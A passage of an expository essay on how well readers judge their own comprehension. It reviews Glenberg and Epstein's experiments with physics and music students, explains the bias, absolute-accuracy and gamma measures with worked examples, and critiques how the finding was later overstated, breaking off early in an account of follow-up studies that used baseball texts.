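# Domain expertise and the calibration of one's own comprehension

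## How a reader's judgement of comprehension is scored

Calibration of comprehension is how closely a reader's belief about how well they understood a text matches their performance on a test of it. Psychologists have measured it since the early 1980s, mostly with university students and short expository passages. People who already know a subject understand texts about it better, but they don't necessarily judge better how well they have understood a particular text. *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein, 1987), the study usually cited on this point, found that the more physics courses students had taken, the less their confidence about physics texts was related to how well they answered questions on them.

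The question matters to anyone who relies on a specialist. When a surgeon tells a colleague that she has read the case file, or a programmer approves code that an AI system wrote, other people assume that the specialist understood the material. They also assume, usually without thinking about it, that the specialist would have noticed any part he or she didn't understand. Expertise is good evidence for the first assumption, and the experiments test whether it is also evidence for the second. The question matters for the reader's own work too. People tend to stop reading when they believe they have understood, as Glenberg and Epstein point out, so a reader who is wrong about this stops too early.

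### Readers who missed contradictions

An early way to detect a false sense of understanding was to plant an error in a text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, first tried this with a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in visual perception. A late passage contradicted something implied by earlier ones. In the second of two pilot studies, 95% of the readers were confident that they understood the late passage, but interviews afterwards showed that none of them had noticed anything wrong. However, about half of those readers had already said they were unsure of the middle of the text, so perhaps few of them could have been expected to notice the contradiction.

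In their main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues used contradictions that readers could detect without making an inference. Ninety-four students from introductory psychology courses each read three short texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. In two of the three, the last two sentences contradicted each other. The text on politics, for instance, described erratic changes in voters' opinions and then explained why those opinions were stable. The experimenters told the students that a text might contain contradictions, asked them to search for them, and went through a practice text aloud to show them what to look for. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4.

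The share of students who missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4 ran from 6% in the easiest version to 51% in the hardest. It rose when two introductory paragraphs came before the critical one, and when the final sentence presented its content as new information instead of referring back to what the reader had just read. In the version with both features, 29 of 47 students missed the contradiction, and 24 of those 29 rated their understanding 3 or 4. So did 16 of the 18 who found it, so a high rating barely indicated whether a reader had caught the error. A student can miss one sentence and still understand most of a text, and a rating of 3 out of 4 allows for some gaps. The 51% is therefore weak evidence about how much students understood, but stronger evidence that their ratings did not reflect a specific lapse, even one they had been asked to look for.

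Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers assume they understand a text, without checking as they go, until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a phrase that refers back to something the text never said. The psychologists suspected that this habit serves people worst in subjects that are new to them, which would give specialists an advantage. But their account could also put specialists at a disadvantage, because unfamiliar terms are one of the signals that make a reader stop, and specialists meet very few of them.

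### The standard task

A planted contradiction tests for one kind of lapse at one point in a text. To find out whether readers can tell which texts they have understood, an experimenter gives them several texts, asks how confident they are about each and tests them on each. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, trace this design, which later research has largely kept, to three experiments that Glenberg and Epstein published in 1985.

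Participants in those experiments read 15 one-paragraph texts on a variety of topics, each explaining a central principle. For each text, they then saw the principle again, rated their confidence that they could use it to judge an inference, and decided whether a given inference was valid. Glenberg and Epstein correlated each participant's 15 confidence ratings with the 15 right or wrong answers. This correlation measures relative accuracy, also called resolution, which is whether people are more confident about the items they get right than about those they get wrong. The average correlation did not differ reliably from zero in any of the three experiments. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1986) reported in *Enhancing Calibration* that neither practice nor moving the confidence rating to just before the test question raised it.

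It matters whether readers judge their comprehension before answering the test questions (a prediction) or afterwards (a postdiction). In the third experiment in *Calibration of comprehension* (1985), participants did both. According to Matuschak's reading notes on the paper, the correlation was -0.04 for predictions and 0.33 for postdictions. When participants then predicted how they would do on a further inference from the same text, it was 0.38, although the 1987 experiment did not reproduce this last gain. A likely reason postdictions do better is that answering a question shows readers how easily the relevant point comes to mind and how long the inference takes to check. A specialist who says "I have checked this" is normally in the same position as a reader making a prediction, because nobody has yet asked the questions that would show where the gaps are.

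Glenberg and his co-workers concluded that readers can generally barely detect differences in their own comprehension. They had considered whether their tests were at fault. In one experiment of the 1986 report, 80 students read 15 texts. Half judged inferences, and half picked out the sentence that had appeared word for word in the text. Within each half, some took the test straight after each text and others after reading all 15. Another experiment added a test of recognising ideas from the text. Confidence was mostly poorly related to performance whatever the test and the delay, and Glenberg and his co-workers argued that unreliable testing could not account for this.

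Wiley and colleagues doubted that the tests had been good enough. The early experiments asked only one question about each paragraph, and several researchers had since shown that estimates of relative accuracy rise when each text has more than one question. This is expected because a reader who has understood nothing can still get half of all true/false questions right by guessing. One answer is therefore a poor indicator of understanding, and even well-founded ratings cannot correlate strongly with it.

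Later averages partly support this. Wiley and colleagues report a mean correlation of +.27 across 25 studies from the laboratory of psychologist Ruth Maki. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, a meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), reports an average of +.24 for readers who received no training or other help. The zeros of 1985 therefore lie at the bottom of the range, and the typical reader has some ability, though a modest one, to tell the better understood text from the worse. People who learn lists of word pairs and judge after a delay how well they will remember each one can be far more accurate. In a 1991 experiment cited by Wiley and colleagues, the correlation reached +.93.

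Some experiments still produce near-zero correlations, and one suggested cause is overlap among the texts' topics. *Conceptual overlap among texts impedes comprehension monitoring* describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of two sets of texts, which differed in how much their topics overlapped. Greater overlap made participants worse at monitoring their comprehension. Texts within one field overlap a good deal, so a low correlation for physicists reading physics could be partly due to the similarity of the texts, unless the comparison group reads the same texts.

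How accurate a reader's ratings appear also depends on what the test measures. Theories of reading distinguish memory for a text's words and statements from the reader's mental model of the situation it describes. After reading about the circulation of the blood, a student may remember the sentences or be able to explain how blood moves through the heart, and a question can test either. If readers rate one and the experimenter tests the other, the ratings will look inaccurate for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. Wiley and colleagues also suspect that readers could have answered some of the early inference questions without reading the text. This is a more serious problem when comparing experts with novices, because experts are more likely to be able to answer from what they already knew. An expert's high score may then show nothing about how well they understood the text,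 in which case a confident rating that matches it isn't evidence that they monitored their understanding well.

### Three scores from one set of answers

Suppose a reader predicts a test score for each of *n* texts and then takes the tests. For text *i*, let *pᵢ* be the predicted score and *sᵢ* the actual score. An experimenter can compare the predictions with the scores in more than one way.

Confidence bias is mean confidence minus mean performance:

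bias = (1/*n*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *sᵢ*)

A positive bias indicates overconfidence and a negative bias indicates underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a reader can have a bias of zero and still misjudge their comprehension of every text.

Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted scores come to the actual ones, whatever the direction of the error. A common way to express it is the mean absolute error, where lower is better:

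mean absolute error = (1/*n*) × Σ|*pᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Both of these measures require predictions on the same scale as the scores. Someone who rates confidence from "very low" to "very high" and then answers one true/false question has not predicted a score, so early experiments of that sort can measure only relative accuracy.

For relative accuracy the usual statistic is gamma, written *G*, a rank correlation computed within one person. Take every possible pair of texts and set aside any pair in which the two predictions are equal or the two scores are equal. Of the pairs that remain, let *C* be the number in which the text with the higher prediction also has the higher score, and *D* the number in which it has the lower score. Then, in the form that Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, give it:

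*G* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*G* runs from -1, when every remaining pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when all are in the right order. Researchers prefer it to an ordinary correlation with right and wrong answers partly because the maximum of such a correlation depends on how many answers are right.

An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. An expert and a novice each read five texts, predict how many of the five questions on each text they will answer correctly, and then take the tests.

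| Text | Expert's prediction | Expert's score | Novice's prediction | Novice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The expert predicts an average of 4.6 correct answers per text and gets 4.4, a bias of +0.2. The predictions are off by one point on each of the first three texts and exact on the last two, so the mean absolute error is 0.6. The novice's predictions are much less accurate by both measures. The novice predicts an average of 3.8 correct answers and gets 1.4, a bias of +2.4, and because every error is an overestimate, the mean absolute error is also 2.4.

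Gamma compares texts in pairs, and five texts make ten pairs. Seven of the expert's pairs have a tie in the predictions or the scores, so they are left out. Of the other three, one is in the right order (texts 4 and 5) and two are in the wrong order (text 2 against text 1, and text 2 against text 3), so *G* = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The novice has three ties and seven usable pairs, all in the right order, so *G* = 1. The novice badly misjudged how much he or she understood, but correctly predicted which text would go better in every usable pair.

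Gamma can be converted to a probability. Among pairs without ties, *G* is the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Since the two shares add up to 1, when two texts differ in both confidence and result, the one the reader is more confident about has the better result with probability (1 + *G*)/2. This probability is 1 for the novice in the table and .33 for the expert, where chance would give .50. Treated as a gamma, the +.24 of the 2020 meta-analysis corresponds to a probability of .62.

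The right measure depends on how the judgement will be used. A client who only needs to know whether the expert has broadly understood a file can rely on this expert's judgement. A client who can afford a second opinion on only one of the five texts, and asks the expert which one, will get bad advice, because the expert's lowest predictions were for texts 2 and 4, and the expert understood text 2 perfectly. The novice's predictions are much too high, but someone who knew the size of the bias could correct them. Subtracting 2.4 from each reduces the mean absolute error to 0.48, slightly below the expert's 0.6. No correction that simple would fix predictions that rank the texts in the wrong order.

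The expert's gamma also depends on very few pairs of texts. If the expert had got one more question right on the first text, two of the three usable pairs would have been in the right order and *G* would have been +1/3. This problem is common among good readers, because when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, many pairs are tied. Gamma is undefined for a reader who answers every question correctly or gives every text the same rating. Experimenters have to leave such readers out of the analysis, including any expert who understood everything. Errors in individual gammas average out over many texts and readers, but a mean gamma for experts still needs more data than one for people whose scores vary widely.

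Measures can also disagree in real readers. Markovich, Dorfberger and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Monitoring in Reading*, found that more fluent developing readers had better resolution through better comprehension, but that fluency in itself was associated with larger calibration errors and overconfidence. Whether fluency appears to help or harm self-assessment can therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses.

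That literature uses "calibration" in two senses. Glenberg and Epstein use it for relative accuracy, the correlation between confidence and performance, while many later authors use it for absolute accuracy. In *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025), for example, people are well calibrated when their confidence closely matches their performance. In the older sense, the novice in the table is perfectly calibrated and the expert is calibrated worse than chance, but in the newer sense the expert is well calibrated and the novice is not. People often conclude from the 1987 experiment that "experts are poorly calibrated", but that conclusion is about relative accuracy, so we can't infer from it whether experts are overconfident.

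### Higher scores and lucky guesses

Experts score higher than novices on tests in their own subject, and this alone can affect measures of how well readers monitor their comprehension, even when both groups monitor it equally well. Rahnev (2025), who compared many measures of metacognition (people's knowledge of their own mental states), treats task performance as a nuisance variable that should not affect a good measure. Researchers studying visual perception can make the stimuli fainter or clearer until everyone performs equally well. Researchers comparing experts with novices on the same texts can hardly equalize performance, since the difference in scores is a large part of what makes them experts and novices.

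A reader's absolute accuracy depends partly on test performance. Suppose two readers write down a 4 for every text out of habit, without considering how well they understood it. One knows the subject and gets four questions right each time, for a mean absolute error of 0. The other gets one right each time, for an error of 3. The knowledgeable reader looks like an excellent judge of his or her own understanding, even though neither reader assessed it. Hu and colleagues make the general point that absolute accuracy is calculated from the difference between the judgement and the test score, so it can correlate with performance even without self-knowledge. The direction of the correlation depends on whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate their scores. A higher score narrows the gap if most people overestimate, but widens it if most underestimate, in which case the better performer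 comes out as underconfident.

Measures of relative accuracy can also depend on test performance when the test permits guessing, even though gamma uses only the order of the texts. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, showed that guessing on multiple-choice tests distorts the measure differently for low and high performers. A reader may know that they did not understand a text, give it a low rating, and then guess the right answer. This lowers gamma as if the rating had been wrong. Weak performers guess more often, so guessing lowers their gamma more.

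An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two readers each answer one true/false question on each of 16 texts. Both monitor their comprehension perfectly, in the sense that each is more confident about every text whose question she can answer than about any text whose question she cannot, and neither gives two texts the same rating. The strong reader knows 12 answers and guesses the other 4, getting 2 of them right. Her 14 right and 2 wrong answers make 28 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Of these, 24 pair an answer she knew with a failed guess, and her ratings put them in the correct order. The other 4 pair a lucky guess with an unlucky one. Her ratings can't predict which guesses succeed, so on average 2 of these pairs are in the correct order and 2 are reversed. Her gamma is (26 − 2)/28, or .86. The weak reader knows 4 answers and guesses 12, getting 6 of them right. Her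 10 right and 6 wrong answers make 60 pairs, of which 24 are in the correct order and the remaining 36 split evenly on average. Her gamma is (42 − 18)/60, or .40. If guesses never succeeded, both readers would have a gamma of 1.

A difference between groups in how well confidence predicts performance can come from the test rather than the readers. In a 1984 study by Maki and Berry, summarised by Glenberg and colleagues, students read a chapter from a psychology textbook and took a test a day later. The average correlation between confidence and performance was .15 for students who scored above the median and -.03 for those below it. Better students may judge their own comprehension more accurately, but if the test allowed guessing, they may also have guessed less.

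On true/false and multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses lower the relative accuracy of people who know less, which biases comparisons with novices in favour of experts. Guessing could therefore explain a finding that experts have higher relative accuracy on such a test, but not a finding that they have lower relative accuracy, although ties and a shortage of wrong answers may still make the latter unreliable. It is better to use a test on which guessing rarely helps. For this reason, Hu and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to experiments in which people had to recall the answer, and found that good learners were slightly poorer monitors.

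## The 1987 experiment with physics and music students

The near-zero correlations that Glenberg and Epstein found in 1985 did not match their own experience as readers, because they felt they could usually tell what they had understood. Then they noticed that the texts that came to mind most easily were in their own fields, whereas their experiments had used texts on a mix of topics that few participants knew well. Perhaps people judge their comprehension well only in subjects they know.

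Glenberg and Epstein also saw how this impression could be wrong. A physicist who reads one article on physics and another on music theory, and expects to do better on a test of the physics article, will usually be right. But she can predict this from knowing which subject she studied, without noticing anything about either article. Her correct prediction doesn't show whether she can tell a physics article she has understood from one she hasn't. To separate the two abilities, Glenberg and Epstein gave the same people many texts in each of two fields.

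### Thirty-two texts and five questions about each

The participants were 70 people recruited at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who had taken at least two university courses in either physics or music theory. The number of courses was the measure of expertise. A graduate student in physics wrote 16 one-paragraph texts at an introductory level, and a graduate student in music theory wrote another 16. On each of two days, participants read eight physics texts alternating with eight music texts. They read at their own pace and could reread a text, but couldn't go back to it after turning the page. After reading all of the day's texts, they answered five questions on each.

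One of the music texts was about the theory of organic unity, which became a standard for judging music in the early 19th century. The theory compared a composition to a living body. Every part of a successful work was essential, no part could replace another, and no part could stand alone as a successful work. The text also described problems with the theory, including that most composers before about 1600 or after about 1910 weren't aiming for this kind of unity.

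For the first of the five questions, the prediction, participants rated from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high) how confident they were that they could judge an inference about how the parts of a composition relate to each other according to the theory. On the next page they marked true or false the statement that under the theory "it is not possible to improve some compositions by deleting specific parts". They then rated their confidence in that answer, which is the postdiction. Next they rated how confident they were that they could judge another inference from the same principle. Finally they judged the inference that the theory doesn't explain why a single movement is often complete and performable without the others.

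The correct answer to this item depends on how a reader interprets its wording. The text implies that cutting a part would damage a successful work, but not that it would damage an unsuccessful one. A reader who takes the statement to mean that cuts can't improve some compositions should answer "true", while one who takes it to mean that cuts can't improve any composition should answer "false". Two people who understood the text equally well could therefore get different scores, and neither could have foreseen this when they rated their confidence.

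Glenberg and Epstein excluded six participants who had not fully described their background, and three who had answered every question correctly or had always chosen the highest rating, which makes gamma undefined. For another 11, they could not compute gamma in at least one of the analyses. This left 50 people in all the analyses. The excluded people whose backgrounds were known had taken slightly more courses, with an average of 3.1 in physics compared with 2.6 for those who remained.

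Few of the remaining 50 were experts in the usual sense. They had taken 0 to 11 physics courses (about 2.6 on average) and 0 to 15 music courses (about 2.8 on average). The researchers also scored experience outside courses, such as working as a laboratory assistant or giving music lessons, from 0 to 3, where 3 meant professional-level experience. The average for physics was 0.26, and nobody scored above 2.

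### Good predictions between fields, poor ones within them

Each additional physics course was associated with a rise of 0.16 points in confidence on the physics texts and 2.75 percentage points in correct answers. However, it was also associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in correct answers on the *music* texts, slightly more than the 1.2 points for each additional music course. People who take many physics courses may be better at judging inferences in general, so the number of courses is not a pure measure of physics knowledge.

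The average gammas within each field were as follows.

| Judgement | Music texts | Physics texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the first inference | .06 | .02 |
| Postdiction after the first inference | .42 | .36 |
| Prediction before the second inference | .06 | .02 |

Within each field, none of the gammas for predictions differed reliably from zero. When Glenberg and Epstein computed one gamma across all 16 of a day's music and physics texts, the average was .18 on the first day and .30 on the second, both reliably above zero. Participants could predict which field they would do better in, but not which texts they would do well on within a field.

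Participants with higher average confidence also tended to get higher average scores, with a correlation of .51 on the first day and .37 on the second. Picking the more confident of two participants to answer a physics question would therefore have worked reasonably well. But knowing which of two physics texts a participant felt more confident about would have been almost no help in predicting which one they would do better on.

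The postdictions were much more accurate than the predictions, and their accuracy did not depend on how many courses people had taken, so those who knew more physics were about as good as anyone else at recognising a wrong answer once they had given it. Glenberg and Epstein took the postdictions as evidence that their test was sound, because readers' confidence after answering correlated with their performance on the same true/false questions, which they had failed to predict. This correlation shows that the answers weren't pure noise, but not how accurate a prediction could have been, because a reader who has seen the question can notice new things, such as an ambiguous statement or the fact that they are guessing.

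Participants' gammas on the two days were almost uncorrelated (-.03), while the correlation was .84 for average confidence and .37 for the proportion of correct answers. With 16 texts and one question on each, a single person's gamma is mostly luck. The experiment can therefore support some conclusions about groups, but it can't identify which individuals are good or bad judges of their own comprehension.

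### The physics regression

The averages hide differences between people with more and fewer courses. To estimate these differences, Glenberg and Epstein used a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the data. For gamma on the physics texts, the line was:

*G* = 0.3740 − (0.0213 × music courses) − (0.1165 × physics courses)

This gives a gamma of .32 for a person with the average number of music courses and no physics courses, and .02 for a person with the average number of courses in each subject. The claim that experts are worse judges of their own comprehension comes from this drop.

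The table below extends the same line for gamma to the participant with the most physics courses. It does the same for confidence and correct answers, using Glenberg and Epstein's regression for each measure. All rows assume the average number of music courses.

| Physics courses | Confidence (1 to 6) | Correct answers | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.31 | 72% | .32 |
| 2.56 (average) | 4.72 | 79% | .02 |
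| 11 (maximum) | 6.07 | 102% | −.97 |

For a student with 11 courses, two of the three predictions are impossible, since nobody can answer 102% of the questions correctly or give a rating of 6.07 on a six-point scale. The predicted gamma of -.97 is possible but not believable. It would mean that when two physics texts differed in both confidence and result, the one the student was more confident about would have the correct answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 50% for a student with no insight. To score that low, a student would have to know very well which texts they had understood and then report the opposite.

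The trouble is that most participants had taken few physics courses, while the maximum of 11 is 3.5 standard deviations above the average. In a regression, people far from the average influence the slope much more than people near it. The participant with 11 courses accounts for about a quarter of the total squared variation in physics courses among the 50 participants. If we ignore music courses, changing that one person's gamma from -1 to +1 would change the slope by about 0.06, which is half its reported size.

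That person's gamma was also likely to be among the least reliable, because high scorers leave few usable pairs of texts. For example, a student who missed only one of the 16 physics questions but happened to be sure of that text would get a strongly negative gamma.

The regression therefore can't support any estimate of how well physicists judge their comprehension of physics texts. It can support a narrower comparison between people who had taken no physics and people who had taken a few courses. Since everyone had at least two courses in one of the fields, those with no physics were music students. The number of physics courses had almost no relation to gamma on the music texts (a slope of +0.012), so these students weren't simply better at the task. Any explanation has to account for why physics courses mattered only for the physics texts.

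### Confidence as a statement about oneself

Glenberg and Epstein proposed that people with some expertise based their ratings on how well they thought they knew the field, rather than on the text itself. They called this self-classification. On this account, a physics student gives a physics text a high rating because he thinks "I'm good at physics", and a music text a low one because he thinks "I don't know much about music". These beliefs are accurate enough to predict which field he will do better in, but not which of two physics texts, because they apply equally to both.

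People without such a belief must base their ratings on something else. Glenberg and Epstein suggested that those who had taken no physics might have really tried to assess how well they understood each physics text, which would explain their higher gamma. On this account, physics courses lower gamma because they give students a reason to stop trying.

To test the idea, they checked whether ratings built from course counts alone would predict performance as well as the participants' own ratings did. They entered each participant's number of physics and music courses into the regression equations for confidence. This gave each participant one simulated rating for all 16 physics texts and another for all 16 music texts. For example, a student with six physics courses and no music courses would get about 5.5 for every physics text and 4.0 for every music text.

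Suppose this student answered 14 physics questions and 11 music questions correctly. Texts in the same field have the same simulated rating, so gamma excludes pairs within a field. Of the pairs with one text from each field, 14 × 5 = 70 combine a correct physics answer with a wrong music answer, as the ratings predict, and 2 × 11 = 22 combine a wrong physics answer with a correct music answer. The simulated gamma is (70 − 22)/92, or .52, although the ratings contain no information about how the student read any text.

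For the 43 people with usable data, the average gamma across all 32 texts was .22 for the simulated ratings and .20 for the real ones. The simulated and real gammas correlated at .57. Glenberg and Epstein concluded that the participants' confidence contained no more useful information than their lists of courses.

Two problems weaken the comparison. Both gammas use the same right and wrong answers, so a physics student who happened to do very well on physics and badly on music would tend to get a high value on both. Some of the correlation of .57 must come from this. The two averages also cover different pairs of texts. The simulated gamma uses only pairs with one text from each field, while the real gamma also includes pairs within a field. Those make up 240 of the 496 pairs, and the ratings were nearly useless for them. If the two kinds of pairs counted about equally, and gamma within fields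 was about .04, participants would have needed a gamma of roughly .36 on the pairs between fields to reach .20 overall. That is well above the simulation's .22 on the same kind of pair.

So participants probably knew something that their course counts didn't capture, though it may not have been about the texts. A student knows whether she found her physics courses easy and whether she has played the violin since childhood, and both could help her judge which field suits her. Self-classification is still a plausible explanation, but the simulation doesn't rule out that participants paid some attention to what they had read.

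Another result fits the hypothesis better. At the end of the second day, participants looked through all 32 texts again and rated their familiarity with each topic. Within each person, these ratings correlated with the earlier confidence ratings at an average of .63. Unlike the simulated ratings, the familiarity ratings varied from text to text within a field, yet their gamma with performance was only .23. Participants were apparently more confident about physics topics they recognised, but recognising a topic didn't help them much with the question.

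Self-classification also implies a lower limit on gamma, which the regression line doesn't include. If experts replace a weak method with one that can't distinguish between texts, their gamma within a field should drop to zero and stay there rather than become strongly negative. The data are consistent with this. If a third of the participants had a true gamma of about .3 on the physics texts and the rest had zero, the average would be .10, and the observed .02 is within one standard error of that.

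Glenberg and Epstein thought their procedure had encouraged people to classify themselves. Participants knew they had been chosen for their courses in physics or music, and the texts switched between the two fields on every page. A radiologist who spends a morning reading radiology reports gets no such reminder. The hypothesis might therefore apply less to specialists at work than to these students, or it might apply just as much if specialists don't need reminding.

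### Familiarity with a subject in general readers

A related explanation covers people with no special expertise. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987), the published version of their 1986 report, argues that readers commonly judge their familiarity with a text's general subject and treat this as a measure of what they learned from the text. In their view, this is easier than assessing the text itself, especially after reading many texts in a row. It also seems to work, because people do perform better in subjects they know.

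In one experiment, Glenberg and colleagues used 88 psychology students and 15 texts on various topics. They measured familiarity and confidence in separate groups because asking the same people about both might have prompted them to make their answers agree. One group rated how familiar they were with the principle in each text, another tried to recall it, and a third rated their confidence and judged the inferences. The researchers then averaged each measure for each text and compared the averages.

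Texts that were more familiar to one group received higher confidence ratings from another, with a correlation of .66. Recall also correlated with confidence (.40), but that correlation fell to -.03 once the researchers controlled for familiarity. The correlation between familiarity and confidence was still .57 after they controlled for recall. So confidence rose with familiarity, even though familiarity had almost no relation to how well people judged the inferences on the test (.04). These correlations were calculated across 15 texts, so they don't show how any one reader arrived at a rating.

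The results also leave open whether readers found the subject familiar or remembered the sentence from the text. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 students, the researchers showed the central principle either in its original words or in a paraphrase. Students in one experiment found the original wording more familiar (5.17 against 4.59 on a six-point scale). In the other, the wording made no reliable difference to confidence (4.87 for the original and 4.95 for the paraphrase). Glenberg and colleagues inferred that confidence must come from familiarity with the subject, because it did not come from familiarity with the sentence. They called this evidence consistent with their hypothesis "by default" and not conclusive, which seems right, because readers could ignore the exact wording and still consider how well they had understood the paragraph.

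These experiments make it more plausible that the physics students relied on a general sense of their subject, since people with much less knowledge appear to do something similar. They can't show that expertise makes judgements worse, because none of the participants was an expert. They also weaken the contrast between experts and novices, because if ordinary readers judge by familiarity with a subject, music students reading about physics may have done so too.

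### Objections to the physics result

Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) gave the fullest critique of the experiment in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*. They knew of no replication of the 1987 result, although more than 100 publications had cited it as evidence that expertise or familiarity harms people's judgements of their comprehension. They raised several problems with the evidence and ran a modified version of the experiment with texts about baseball.

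Their main objection was statistical. Glenberg and Epstein had found that the slope for physics courses differed between physics texts (−0.1165) and music texts (+0.0120), but two slopes can differ from each other without either one differing reliably from zero. To show that gamma on physics texts falls as people take more physics, Glenberg and Epstein needed to test the physics slope against zero, and they didn't report that test. They also didn't report how much of the variation in gamma the number of courses explained.

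The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. The standard error of the slope depends on how widely the gammas scatter around the line (a standard deviation of about 0.58), how widely the number of physics courses varies (2.38), the number of participants, and the correlation between physics and music courses (−.44):

standard error ≈ 0.58 / (2.38 × √49 × √(1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 0.039

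The slope of −0.1165 is therefore about three standard errors below zero, which would normally count as clear evidence of a decline. The same calculation implies that physics and music courses together explain about 17% of the variation in gamma on the physics texts. Jee and colleagues were right that the paper left out a necessary test, but the result would probably have been significant. The calculation doesn't resolve the problem of the skewed course counts, because it assumes that no single participant has too much influence and that gamma is equally reliable for everyone. Only the individual scores could show whether the decline depends on the few participants who had taken the most courses.

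A more serious objection is that music showed no similar effect. Each additional music course lowered gamma on music texts by only 0.025, about one standard error from zero, and lowered it on physics texts by almost as much (0.021). The equations predict a lower gamma on music texts (−.05) than on physics texts (.25) for a student with six music courses and no physics. This resembles the pattern in physics, but nearly all of the gap is also predicted for a student with no courses in either field.

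The predictions for the second inference give even less support to a general effect. Each additional physics course again lowered gamma on the physics texts, by 0.092, so the physics result held up with a new rating and a new question, though with largely the same people and texts. But each additional music course raised gamma on the music texts by 0.031. Glenberg and Epstein wrote in their discussion that both sets of predictions became less accurate with experience in a field, significantly so for physics, but their own figures for the second inference show the opposite for music.

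Jee and colleagues also objected to measuring comprehension with one true/false item per text. As the organic unity example shows, a single item can misclassify readers who understood the text. Glenberg and Epstein had partly anticipated this objection. They report in a footnote that gammas computed from the average score on both inferences, which should be more reliable, were still only .06 for music and −.05 for physics. Two items are still few, so a better test might have raised both figures. But such unreliability normally pulls gammas towards zero for everyone, so it doesn't readily explain why students who had taken no physics did better on the physics texts than students who had.

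Lucky guesses can't explain the decline in physics either, since they should have made the physics students look better than the music students on physics texts. The decline appeared despite this bias, so the true decline may have been larger than reported.

Jee and colleagues criticised measuring expertise by the number of courses taken, since many participants had taken only one or two. A direct test of knowledge would have given a wider spread of scores and measured more precisely what people knew. Knowledge of physics would also have been easier to separate from the general ability that seems to have helped physics students on the music texts.

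The most secure result is therefore that a few university courses in a subject didn't enable people to tell which introductory texts in it they had understood, in either physics or music. The experiment also gives good evidence that people can predict that they will do better in their own field than in another, and that, whatever their background, they can judge an answer fairly well after giving it. The decline in physics was probably present in this sample, but it was found in only one of two fields, and the participants were students. Establishing that knowledge makes these judgements worse would require other subjects and better tests.

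### How the result became a claim about experts

Some of the overstatement began with the 1987 paper, whose abstract states that expertise in a domain was inversely related to calibration, without mentioning that this held only for physics. Glenberg and colleagues had described the same experiment more carefully in their 1986 report, writing that expertise was uncorrelated with calibration for the music students and negatively correlated for the physics students. The introduction to the 1987 paper also cites studies of overconfidence, including Oskamp's work on clinical psychologists, as evidence that experts can't predict their performance within their field. But the experiment measured only relative accuracy, so it could not test for overconfidence.

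In 1994 the psychologists Jacoby, Bjork and Kelley described the result in *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering*, a chapter in the National Research Council's widely read review of research on training and performance. They correctly reported that participants could predict their performance across fields. They then wrote that expertise within a field was inversely related to calibration, meaning that "experts were more confident than they should have been". They did not mention that this relationship was missing in music. They concluded that "an expert is even more subject to illusions of comprehension than is a novice".

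In the National Research Council chapter's passage on expertise, the three psychologists described a correlation as a level of confidence, and students with a few physics courses as experts in general. One page earlier, they had distinguished relative accuracy from overconfidence. They defined calibration as a correlation between predicted and actual performance, and reported that people's feelings of knowing an answer are reasonably well calibrated despite being overconfident.

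The chapter also treated the proposed cause as largely settled. It attributed the result to experts mistaking familiarity with their field for comprehension of the text, and only the word "apparently" marked this as an interpretation. Self-classification would make experts equally confident about the physics texts they had understood and the ones they had misunderstood. But physics students who had taken more courses also answered more questions correctly. Whether their confidence was too high overall depends on whether it rose faster than their scores, which can't be determined from the 1987 ratings.

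## Later reading experiments in baseball and other subjects

Jee and colleagues reran the 1987 experiment with a different test, and chose baseball as the subject because it makes knowledge easier to separate from general ability. Some students at an American university know the game in great detail and others barely know the rules, and the difference has no obvious connection with intelligence or reading ability. Physics was less suitable because students who had taken more physics courses also did better on the music texts.

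### Two studies with the same design

Jee and colleagues recruited 114 psychology students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The students first worked through a practice text, so they knew what sort of questions to expect. They then read five texts about baseball and five on other subjects, such as the potato famine and cell division, each about 400 words long. The baseball texts covered bunting strategy, corked bats, a new batting statistic, the crack of the bat and curve balls. After each text, the students predicted how many of five questions about it they would answer correctly. After each set of five texts, they typed short answers to the questions. At the end they took a 45-item test of baseball knowledge.

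Jee and colleagues used five questions per text and a knowledge test to address their objections to the 1987 experiment. The questions required short answers, which are hard to guess correctly, and were written so that even a baseball expert would need to read the text to answer them. Because the predictions were on the same scale as the scores, the researchers could also calculate absolute accuracy and confidence bias.

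Three years later the same researchers published a fuller study, *The effects of domain knowledge on metacomprehension accuracy* (Griffin, Jee and Wiley, 2009). It had 101 readers and again used five baseball texts, five other texts, five short-answer questions on each text and a 45-item knowledge test. In 2006 they wrote that they planned to recruit more knowledgeable people "for the present study", so some readers may appear in both papers. We should therefore treat the papers as one body of evidence, not as independent replications.

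### Knowledgeable readers predicted their scores better

In the 2006 study, 98 of the 114 students provided usable data. On average, they expected to answer 2.5 of the five questions on each baseball text correctly and got 3.1 right, a bias of −0.6. Knowledge of baseball correlated with both expected scores (.54) and actual scores (.61).

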